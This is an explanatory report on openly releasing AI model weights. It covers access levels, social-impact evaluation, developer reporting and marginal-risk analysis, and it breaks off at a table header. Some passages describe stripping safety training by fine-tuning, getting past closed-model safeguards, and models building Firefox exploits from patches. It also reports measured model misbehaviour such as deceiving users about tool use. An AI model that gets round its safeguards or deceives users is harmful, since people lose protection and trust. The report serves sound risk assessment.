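# Assessing the Social Effects of Openly Released AI Models, and Practices for Responsible Release

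## What is released, and who can use it

An AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Many companies keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the model's output. Others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, change it and pass it on. The company that built the model then has little practical control over what they do with it. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China have all released large language models (systems that read and write text) in this way.

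Openly releasing an AI model affects people well beyond the companies involved. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient records without sending them to anyone, and a person who makes fake intimate images can work just as privately. Developers, researchers and governments therefore try to estimate a release's effects on people and society beforehand and study them afterward. "Responsible release" loosely refers to the steps developers take in response, such as testing a model for dangerous uses, training it to refuse some requests, widening access gradually, or publishing an account of its limits. How much these steps can achieve depends first on what the developer releases and who can use it.

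### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A language model handles text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. To choose the next token, a computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by a series of tables of weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token. During training, the computer compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has them and a modest amount of code can run the model without having the training data or repeating the enormous computation that training required.

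Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. One cheap method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves an original table of weights W untouched and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, which makes 49 million numbers. If B has 7,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 7,000 columns, together they hold 224,000 numbers, less than half a percent of W's total. Only those 224,000 need training. Fine-tuning can give a model a new language or a specialist skill. It can also undo the developer's safety training, since the tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

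A derivative is a modified copy of a released model. People can make one by fine-tuning a model, merging the weights of two or more models, or compressing a model by storing each weight less precisely. They can also make derivatives of derivatives, and they don't need the original developer's help.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, uses the narrower term "open-weight" instead because most of these releases leave out the datasets and the training pipeline.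 Moonshot AI also uses "open-weight" on the page for its *Kimi K3*, and publishes the files under its own licence.

The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, has set conditions for the wider term "open source AI". Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish data that it cannot share. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data do not play the same role as source code in software, since people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data.

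White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, instead classify releases by what comes with the model. They sort 17 components into three cumulative classes. The lowest requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation, the middle adds the training and testing code, and the highest adds the datasets and intermediate weights saved during training. A release whose weights carry usage restrictions gets no class, however much else it includes. The Initiative's test is pass or fail, and White and colleagues grade completeness only among releases that already qualify as open, so Tse and colleagues' description of both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum fits neither very well.

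### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a finer scale of six levels, from total secrecy to total openness. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher, a DeepMind language model (2021) |
| Staged | Access that widens step by step | GLM-5.3 from Z.AI (2026) |
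| Hosted | A chat box or web page on the developer's servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot AI's chat site (2026) |
| API | A connection through which outside programs send requests | Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic (2026) |
| Downloadable | The weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro since November 2026 |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI (2021) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice because each level describes one way to access a model, and a model can have several. GLM-5.3 moved along the scale, going first to vetted security partners, with its weights released last. Gopher and GPT-J are old for this field and come from Solaiman's survey of releases between 2018 and 2022. A current fully closed model is hard to name because people outside the company may not know it exists.

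More open releases let outside researchers check more but give the developer less control. A chat interface lets researchers enter prompts and read the outputs. An API (application programming interface) may also let them fine-tune the model, while the developer logs activity, limits its rate and can shut off accounts. If the weights are released, researchers can study the model's internal workings, but anyone can also disable its content filters.

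However, the scale mostly leaves out what users are permitted to do. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, among the fully open systems. White and colleagues don't dispute which files are public, but they call the model only "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses.

### Why availability is not access

A file that anyone may download can still be useless to most people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability from access, meaning what people need in practice to use a released component. It divides access into three axes and applies them to four leading models of early 2025, two open-weight (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3) and two closed (OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

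Resourcing covers hardware, electricity and the price of each request. To run Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, a user needed at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s, which cost $256,000. Neither figure included the servers around the chips. The developers of the two closed models paid these costs themselves and charged users by the token. Derivatives can require far fewer resources. DeepSeek also published small models trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, and the one with eight billion parameters fits on a personal computer.

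The second axis, technical usability, concerns interfaces, software tools and the skill a person needs. Closed models are often easier to use than open ones. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had run one themselves in code; far fewer had run one in code. Solaiman also discussed the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025, who had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, a closed system. Solaiman attributed this to the easy interface rather than the model behind it. The case shows who could use such a system, but not whether it made any difference to the attack.

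Utility is whether the model offers what a particular group needs, such as a language, image input or room for long documents. Of the four models compared, only DeepSeek v3 had Amharic on its list of supported languages. The two closed models accepted images, while the two open ones handled only text and code. Adding a language also has drawbacks, since the developer may have few people who can monitor how its speakers use the model.

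The axes are a checklist and don't produce a score. Solaiman and colleagues leave it to whoever decides on the release to weigh them. Nearly everything on the list that helps ordinary users also helps attackers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how wide the gap between availability and access has become. Moonshot AI first offered the model through its apps and API, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face. The model, which arrived close behind the best closed models, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, because the network consists largely of separate blocks, or "experts", and a selector picks a few each time. In Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, the selector picks 16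 of 896 experts. This reduces the computation per token but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the selection changes from one token to the next and all the experts have to be ready.

Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the Kimi K3 download at 1,561 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the files alone need twelve chips, and a standard server has eight. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user's deployment report, describes getting the model to run on two such servers. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* instructions start from 32 H200s, or 16 chips of a newer type. At the early-2025 price of $32,000 each, 16 H200s cost $512,000 and 32 cost just over $1 million.

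Anyone with a credit card can use Kimi K3.1 Pro without owning the chips to run it. Microsoft (2026) sells access through its Foundry service at $2.05 per million tokens of input and $10.35 per million of output, while a company named Fireworks runs the model. Summarizing a 75,000-word report would take about 100,000 tokens of input and perhaps 5,000 of output, including the model's intermediate reasoning, and would cost roughly 26 cents. The $512,000 for a private set of chips would buy about two million such summaries. The service can be this cheap because its chips serve many customers at once, whereas one owner's chips would sit idle for much of the day. Moonshot's own API costs about the same, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that its price was half that of Claude Opus 5.5.

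Quality varies from seller to seller. ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies offering the older Kimi K3 in October. One produced 150 tokens a second, while another produced seven, after a wait of nearly a minute for the first token. Customers also give up some of what distinguishes open weights, because they send their data to another company's machines and that company can cut them off.

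### Five properties of open-weight models

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) name five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. They derive both the benefits and the risks of open models from these properties, which makes their list more useful than separate lists of arguments for and against.

The first effect of releasing a model openly is broader access. Universities that could never train a large model can study one, small firms can build products on it, and fraudsters can use the same files. A developer can restrict downloads to people who accept its terms or win its approval, but those people can pass the weights on. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies were circulating freely by March.

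**Greater customisability** lets people adapt a model to languages and professions that large companies neglect. It also spreads the power to decide what a model may say. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, while anyone who fine-tunes an open one can change it. Some social scientists depend on this, for example, because they simulate online behaviour and need a model that will produce toxic speech, which most closed models suppress. Malicious users can also train the safeguards away, and Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Closed models that permit fine-tuning have the same problem, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, though the developers of these models can restrict the method.

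Running a model locally lets a bank or hospital keep confidential records on its own premises. It also lets someone producing propaganda in bulk make unlimited requests and switch off any software that marks the output as AI-generated.

**Irreversibility** is the most serious risk on the list. A developer can ask hosting platforms to stop distributing a model, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and if it repairs a flaw, the repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Permanence is also valuable for science, because a downloaded model stays exactly as it was. Companies regularly retire closed models, and studies that relied on them become impossible to repeat.

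**Monitoring is weak** when people run a model locally, because developers do not see what they do with it. Developers cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to an account. Without usage records, they also have less to learn from when they build the next model. Users, however, gain privacy. Solaiman and colleagues note that monitoring APIs raises worries about surveillance, especially when people enter sensitive or proprietary material.

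Kapoor and colleagues draw five main benefits from these properties: more innovation, faster science, more transparency, less concentrated markets, and a say for more people in how models behave. They attach caveats to most of them. No one can tell for certain from the weights what data, labour or energy went into a model, and researchers studying how bias gets from the data into the model need the data as well as the weights.

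Another difficulty with the claim about markets is that researchers disagree about how open models will affect the variety of applications. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisable models to make applications more varied, so that fewer fail in the same way. Tse and colleagues fear that a large share of applications will be built on a few popular open models and inherit their flaws. Both arguments are conceptual, and which one holds presumably depends on how many base models people build on and how deeply they change them.

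### From developer to user

Several parties shape how an open-weight model affects people, and each has different powers. The **developer** trains the model and decides what to publish. A **modifier** makes derivatives of it. A **hosting platform**, such as Hugging Face, stores the files and lets others download them. An **inference provider** runs the model on its own machines and sells access, as Fireworks does with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The **user** sends requests and uses the answers.

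One party can fill several of these roles. Moonshot develops its models and also runs them for customers. A hobbyist who downloads a small model and fine-tunes it at home is both modifier and user. A sale can also involve more than one company. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fireworks supplies the computing infrastructure, and Microsoft handles deployment and governance for business customers.

People use "host" for both hosting platforms, which store models, and inference providers, which run them, but the two can see and control different things. A hosting platform can take down a file or put conditions on the download, but it can't see how people use the model afterwards. An inference provider handles every request, so it can refuse some and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer could arrange some monitoring with inference providers, because they know which models they are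 running. Such an arrangement can't cover a copy on a private machine.

Modifiers vary widely in skill and money. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who change no weights and rely on published tricks; skilled developers, who can apply LoRA on a single machine; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. One capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not do so themselves. If the model is small, those people need only download it. A stripped copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still need a dozen or more expensive chips, so most of these users would have to either wait for a modifier to shrink it or find an inference provider willing to run it.

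## Evaluating social effects before release

Before publishing a model that people may use to ask about their health, a developer could use a capability benchmark to measure the percentage of a fixed set of medical questions the model answers correctly. A social impact evaluation might compare that percentage across languages, check whether the model reproduces patients' names from its training data, or estimate how much electricity training used. After release, researchers could study a product built on the model to find out whether people follow its advice and get better.

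Before release, a developer can observe effects on users only in a small trial, which limits what the developer can claim. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a study of AI research for social good, recommends matching the evidence to the claim. A benchmark can support a claim about performance on a task, but a claim of real-world benefit needs user studies, field studies or evidence from long-term deployment.

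### Seven categories for the model, five for society

Developers have no official standard for which social effects to evaluate, or how. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework that later researchers have used to compare developers. Thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government worked out its categories in two workshops, and researchers then spent a year collecting existing tests for each. The paper defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, but it concentrates on measurable harms, so the framework is of little use for estimating a release's benefits.

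"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" separates what evaluators can examine in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application, from what they can judge only by studying people and society. Of the seven base-system categories, four concern the model's output: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, and privacy. The other three cover the money, environmental resources, and data-labeling and content-moderation work needed to build and run the model.

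The five societal categories are trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment. They need different methods. An evaluator can test whether a model writes convincing false news, but only repeated surveys can show whether people are losing trust in the news. An experiment can measure how much faster people work with a model, but its effect on employment shows up years later in wages and job numbers, where it is hard to separate from other causes.

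Each of the seven categories connects to at least one of the five. For example, filters that remove hateful text from training data can also remove words that a minority has reclaimed, so the model may work less well for that minority. Solaiman and colleagues therefore suggest retesting for unequal performance after adding safety measures. They recommend giving all categories equal importance and do not set passing scores.

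### Measuring bias, privacy, energy and labour

Evaluators look for bias in a model's output or in its internal representations, for example by measuring how closely those representations associate a job with a gender. In one common test, they give the model a sentence with a missing word and compare the probabilities it assigns to a stereotyped word and a counter-stereotyped one. If the stereotyped word is more probable in 60 of 100 sentences, the model scores 60. A score of 50 would mean no overall preference.

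A model's score on a bias test depends heavily on which groups and sentences the test includes. Most bias tests cover the protected classes in American and United Nations guidelines one at a time, so separate tests for age, sex and nationality can miss a stereotype about older migrant women. Some tests also wrongly flag true statements as biased, such as the statement that a certain population has a high rate of lactose intolerance.

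Scores also change with the setting. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varied the context of such sentences for 13 models. All of them stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the audience had little effect on some models' scores but shifted others by 13 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of this is a fault, since people might also answer differently about 1990. The study leaves a comparison with human answers to future work.

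**Privacy** tests mostly look for memorisation. An evaluator gives the model the opening of a document from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Larger models memorise more, and a passage is more likely to be memorised if it appears many times in the training data. An evaluator without the training data can still try to extract personal details, but may be unable to confirm that a phone number in the output is real. An evaluator may also find little memorised text only because they didn't try the right prompts.

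A count of leaked phone numbers doesn't distinguish a shop's number from a patient's. Solaiman and colleagues treat privacy as dependent on context, with information causing harm when it appears where the person it describes did not expect it. When a model's weights are open, outsiders can search it for personal information for as long as they like, and the developer can't undo a leak they find.

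For **environmental cost**, the usual starting point is a calculation:

energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon emitted per unit of electricity

Suppose 1,000 chips each draw 0.7 kilowatts for 30 days, with 20 percent extra for cooling and other overhead. They use about 605,000 kilowatt-hours. This produces about 242 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only about 30 tonnes on one that emits 0.05 kilograms. An outsider who knows how much energy the chips use but not where they are could therefore misestimate their emissions by a factor of eight.

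The calculation also leaves out chip manufacturing, abandoned training runs, and the electricity people use to run the finished model. Researchers don't agree on what to include in a model's footprint. The electricity used to run an open-weight model is especially hard to measure, since much of the use is private.

Evaluators have to assess **labour** conditions from records, because running the model can't test them. The relevant records show who labelled the data, in which countries, for what pay and under what instructions, and whether people who had to look at violent or abusive material got psychological support. Evaluators can compare these records with published standards such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles, but only if the developer and its contractors release the records.

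### An example: the same questions in five languages

Unequal performance is easier to test than most other categories of social effect, because an evaluator can ask a model the same questions in every language. Solaiman and colleagues recommend judging the model's performance for every group by the criteria used for the group it serves best, and publishing the results for each group.

A developer plans to release an open-weight chat model and lists five languages as supported. An evaluator writes 400 short questions in English about common illnesses and medicines, each with one correct answer. Translators put them into Spanish, Hindi, Swahili and Amharic, and other native speakers check that the answers are still right, because a bad translation would look like a fault in the model. The evaluator then runs all 2,000 questions through the model with the same settings.

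| Language | Correct answers out of 400 | Accuracy | Margin of error (95%) | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 352 | 88% | ±3 points | 60 |
| Spanish | 340 | 85% | ±3 points | 75 |
| Swahili | 272 | 68% | ±5 points | 110 |
| Hindi | 312 | 78% | ±4 points | 120 |
| Amharic | 204 | 51% | ±5 points | 240 |

*Invented numbers.*

This model would score 88 percent on a benchmark in English alone, and its average over all five languages would be 74 percent. An Amharic speaker could not tell from either figure that the model gets half of these questions wrong in Amharic. The gap between English and Spanish is small enough to be due to chance, although comparing the answers question by question might settle whether it is. The 37-point gap between English and Amharic is far too large to be due to chance.

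The last column shows the financial cost. Models split text into tokens in a way that favors the languages most common in their training data, so text in other languages often takes more tokens, and many services charge by the token. Here an Amharic speaker pays four times as much per question as an English speaker, and about seven times as much per correct answer.

Next, the evaluator could tell the model to translate each Amharic question into English before answering. If accuracy rises sharply, the model has the medical knowledge but handles the language badly. The developer could then train it on more Amharic, drop Amharic from the list of supported languages, or publish the table with a warning. The developer should also test any compressed copies it plans to publish, since many people will run only a compressed copy. Solaiman and colleagues list compression among the choices that can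 make bias worse.

Even a careful test like this one can't show how many Amharic speakers will ask the model about medicines, or whether they will check its answers with a nurse.

### Testing a model without knowing its use

A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model often can't know whether it will be used as a tutor, a recruiter's assistant or a companion. One could conclude that testing the model's social effects in advance has little point.

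Good evidence supports part of this objection. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared common bias benchmarks with similar measurements in realistic writing tasks. It calls the benchmarks "trick tests" because their contrived scenarios are designed to provoke biased answers. Bias in one realistic task was largely uncorrelated with bias in another, so a good result on one is a poor guide to results on others. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) adds that many effects come from how people adapt to a system, misuse it or rely on it too much. Tests of the model alone cannot capture these effects.

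However, the objection hardly applies to some of the other categories. The developer has already used the electricity for training and paid the data workers by release day, so later uses of the model don't change either. If a model has memorised a medical record, every application built on its weights contains that record. Even for bias, where the objection is strongest, Solaiman and colleagues defend tests without context as a way to find patterns that would be unacceptable anywhere, though they concede that such tests give only narrow insights. For other patterns, *Contextual StereoSet* recommends requiring that a model's score change little when the tester varies anything that will differ between its future uses, such as the audience.

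Developers can also build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the resulting rates to forecast misbehaviour after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

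When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time. The older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54 percent of the time. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one forecast was much worse, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called "calculator hacking" when the real rate was 35.2. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

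Many developers of open-weight models have no comparable store of conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that the forecasts were weaker but still informative. The method counts what a model writes, not what readers do with it, and old chats can't represent people who will fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Still, the method shows that a developer can test a general-purpose model under conditions close to ordinary use, so not knowing exactly how the model will be used is a poor reason to skip the tests.

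### How much developers report

Most developers publish very little evaluation of social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied the seven base-system categories to 186 reports that developers published with new models and to 248 sources that appeared after release. Evaluators independent of the developer produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer tested its own models alongside others.

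The researchers compiled a list of models from public sources, such as the LMArena leaderboard and a survey of Chinese developers by Concordia AI. Between July and October 2025, they searched the developers' websites for technical reports, model cards and announcements. They used an academic search tool to find peer-reviewed evaluations by third parties, and searched Hugging Face and Google for leaderboards. They counted different sizes of a model released together as one release. The study did not cover tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

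Sixteen volunteers then scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. A report got 0 if it contained nothing on the category, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. For environmental and financial costs, a report also got 1 if it gave hardware details from which a reader could estimate the cost. When two people scored the same item, they gave the same score 85 percent of the time.

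| Category | Release reports with nothing | Average score of release reports | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.54 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.12 | 0 |

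*The average scores combine the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models. A source that evaluated several models counts several times in the last column.*

Overall, developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. This comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because release reports get a zero for every category they omit, while third-party sources were included only if they evaluated something. Release reports averaged about 1.7 in the categories they did cover, which is still well below the third-party average. The study's statistical model shows a large gap in every category except labour, which had no third-party evaluations.

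The study found that open-weight models had roughly twice the odds of a higher score on financial cost and probably did better on environmental cost, but it found no clear advantage in the other five categories. Google's releases had an average score of 1.30, compared with 1.18 for Meta, 0.77 for DeepSeek, 0.29 for Z.AI and 0.25 for Moonshot AI. Third parties mostly evaluate popular American and Chinese models, so a little-known model whose developer reports nothing may have no published evaluation.

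Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. The average score for environmental impact fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025, and the score for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6. New developers that report little could explain part of the decline, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The decline is less certain for bias than for environmental impact because bias scores recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter had only 11 releases.

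To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Interviewees said sensitive content gets the most attention partly because offensive output can quickly embarrass a company and its customers. Others pointed to practical obstacles, including a lack of staff and of good tests for most of the categories.

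The researchers recruited the interviewees through their contacts, and the interviewers showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation. Their answers are plausible, but ten people are too few to establish why a whole industry changed. The fall in environmental reporting is easier to interpret because developers had published such figures before, so they were evidently able to do it.

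Third parties can run bias tests that a company hasn't, but they can't measure the energy used in its training run or inspect its contracts with data workers. Evaluators need to know where a data centre is to find the carbon intensity of its electricity, but one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose the postcode.

The study measured how much developers reported, not the quality of their tests. It also found that some results arrive late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model. By then, many people would have downloaded and modified an open-weight model.

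### Shared formats for results

Even published results can be hard to compare. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one evaluation and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because the evaluators used different testing software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example as a reason for creating its common format for evaluation results. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a multi-institution research group that also produced the 2025 study of developers' reports.

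Each record in the database describes one run of a test. It lists who ran the test, whether they were the model's developer or a third party, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and what the score means, including whether higher or lower is better. It can also include every question and answer. Contributors may leave unknown fields empty, and the database keeps conflicting results side by side. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for about 22,000 models.

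In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reader's guide on top of such records. It flags missing settings, thin documentation and disagreements between evaluators, and offers technical and plain-language views. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the guide's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

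These formats suit tests that produce a score, such as the comparison of languages above. They are less useful for assessing labour conditions, where the missing evidence is a company's own records. The coalition also depends on voluntary contributions, although it has made contributing easier. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, developers and third parties can send a score to the model's page on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record.

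## Measuring what a release adds to existing risk

A test can show that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus. If an encyclopaedia gives the same information, publishing the model's weights may help an attacker very little. To judge a release, a developer therefore has to estimate how much harm people would do without it as well as with it. The difference is the release's marginal risk:

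marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose fraudsters in one country steal $50 million a year and would steal $53 million if a new model came out. The model's marginal risk is the change in expected harm, which is $3 million a year. Fraudsters might use the model in thefts worth $20 million, but they would have committed most of those with other tools. Marginal risk is negative if the model helps banks stop more fraud than it helps criminals commit.

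According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by an international group of experts, there was broad agreement by January 2025 that people should judge the risks of openness by what a release adds to existing risk. People who use this approach can still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they disagree about what would happen without it.

### What belongs in the baseline

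The baseline for measuring marginal risk is everything an attacker could use if the developer kept the weights private, including web search, ordinary software, closed models and open-weight models already released. Attackers will pick whatever works best, so a complete assessment has to include them all. Comparing a new model with web search alone overstates its marginal risk if an existing model would help the attacker just as much.

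The contribution of closed models to existing risk is the hardest to measure. Their developers can block requests and close accounts, so an attacker may get much less from a closed model than it is capable of. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work, because users have got past them by wording prompts carefully or fine-tuning the model. A fair comparison uses what a particular attacker could get from a closed model, which depends on that attacker's skill and patience.

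Using existing open-weight models as the baseline usually gives the lowest estimate of the risk a release adds. Once people can download one capable model, a second, equally capable one adds little risk unless it is cheaper or easier to use. The baseline should arguably also include imminent releases. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in three months, publishing now mostly brings the harm forward by three months. But developers can seldom be sure that a competitor will do this, and those that want to publish have a reason to believe it.

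### Six steps, applied to a browser attack

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step assessment based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst considers one threat at a time because a label such as "cybersecurity risk" covers activities as different as writing malware and finding flaws in software.

The Firefox browser is a recent example. Its maker, Mozilla, sometimes publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out from the code which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version.

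The analyst starts by naming the threat, the attacker and the attacker's resources. In this example, the threat is a web page that reads files and steals saved passwords from anyone who visits it with an outdated version of Firefox. The attacker is a small criminal group with a few thousand dollars and no expert in reverse engineering, which here means working backwards from a fix to the flaw. A state intelligence service would need a separate analysis because it already employs such experts.

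The second step is to estimate the existing risk. Attackers used patch gaps before language models existed, but Anthropic says a shortage of reverse engineers limited them. Closed models have largely removed that limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, built eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 18 Firefox patches. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's public models could also build some. The criminal group would have to get past those safeguards, so only part of this capability belongs in its baseline.

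The third consideration is existing defences. Software companies look for flaws themselves and pay outsiders who report them, and AI now speeds up the search. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. But publishing a fix can itself open a patch gap, so finding more flaws is only a partial defence against this attack.

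The fourth step is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the task to Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Working alone, the model produced exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, which a small group could afford.

This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that criminals have done it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2, which shows only interest. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the newer model significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, though they work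 at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. An uplift study would measure the difference the model makes more directly, by giving one group of people the model and another only the baseline tools, then comparing how well they did the same task.

Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, and defenders can run the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company's head, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Firefox is probably easier to protect than a hospital,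 since one company controls its updates.

Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. This analysis assumes that the experiment's results would hold for future fixes and that criminals could run the model about as cheaply as the researchers did. It also assumes that safeguards would stop the criminals from using closed models instead. If those safeguards fail, much of the marginal risk disappears, because the group could have got its exploits from a closed model.

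On this evidence, capable open-weight models probably add a real risk from groups that lack experts, and much less risk from states that have them. Nobody has measured how large this added risk is.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats themselves in 2024. They rated the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws as low. They knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The Firefox experiment now gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

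Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without consent, finding that open models add to the existing risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older face-swapping techniques. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the fine-tuned model, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, but that platforms could still remove versions fine-tuned to make these images.

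The six steps don't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no way to weigh marginal risk against benefits, leaves out the downsides of withholding a model, and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models.

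| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
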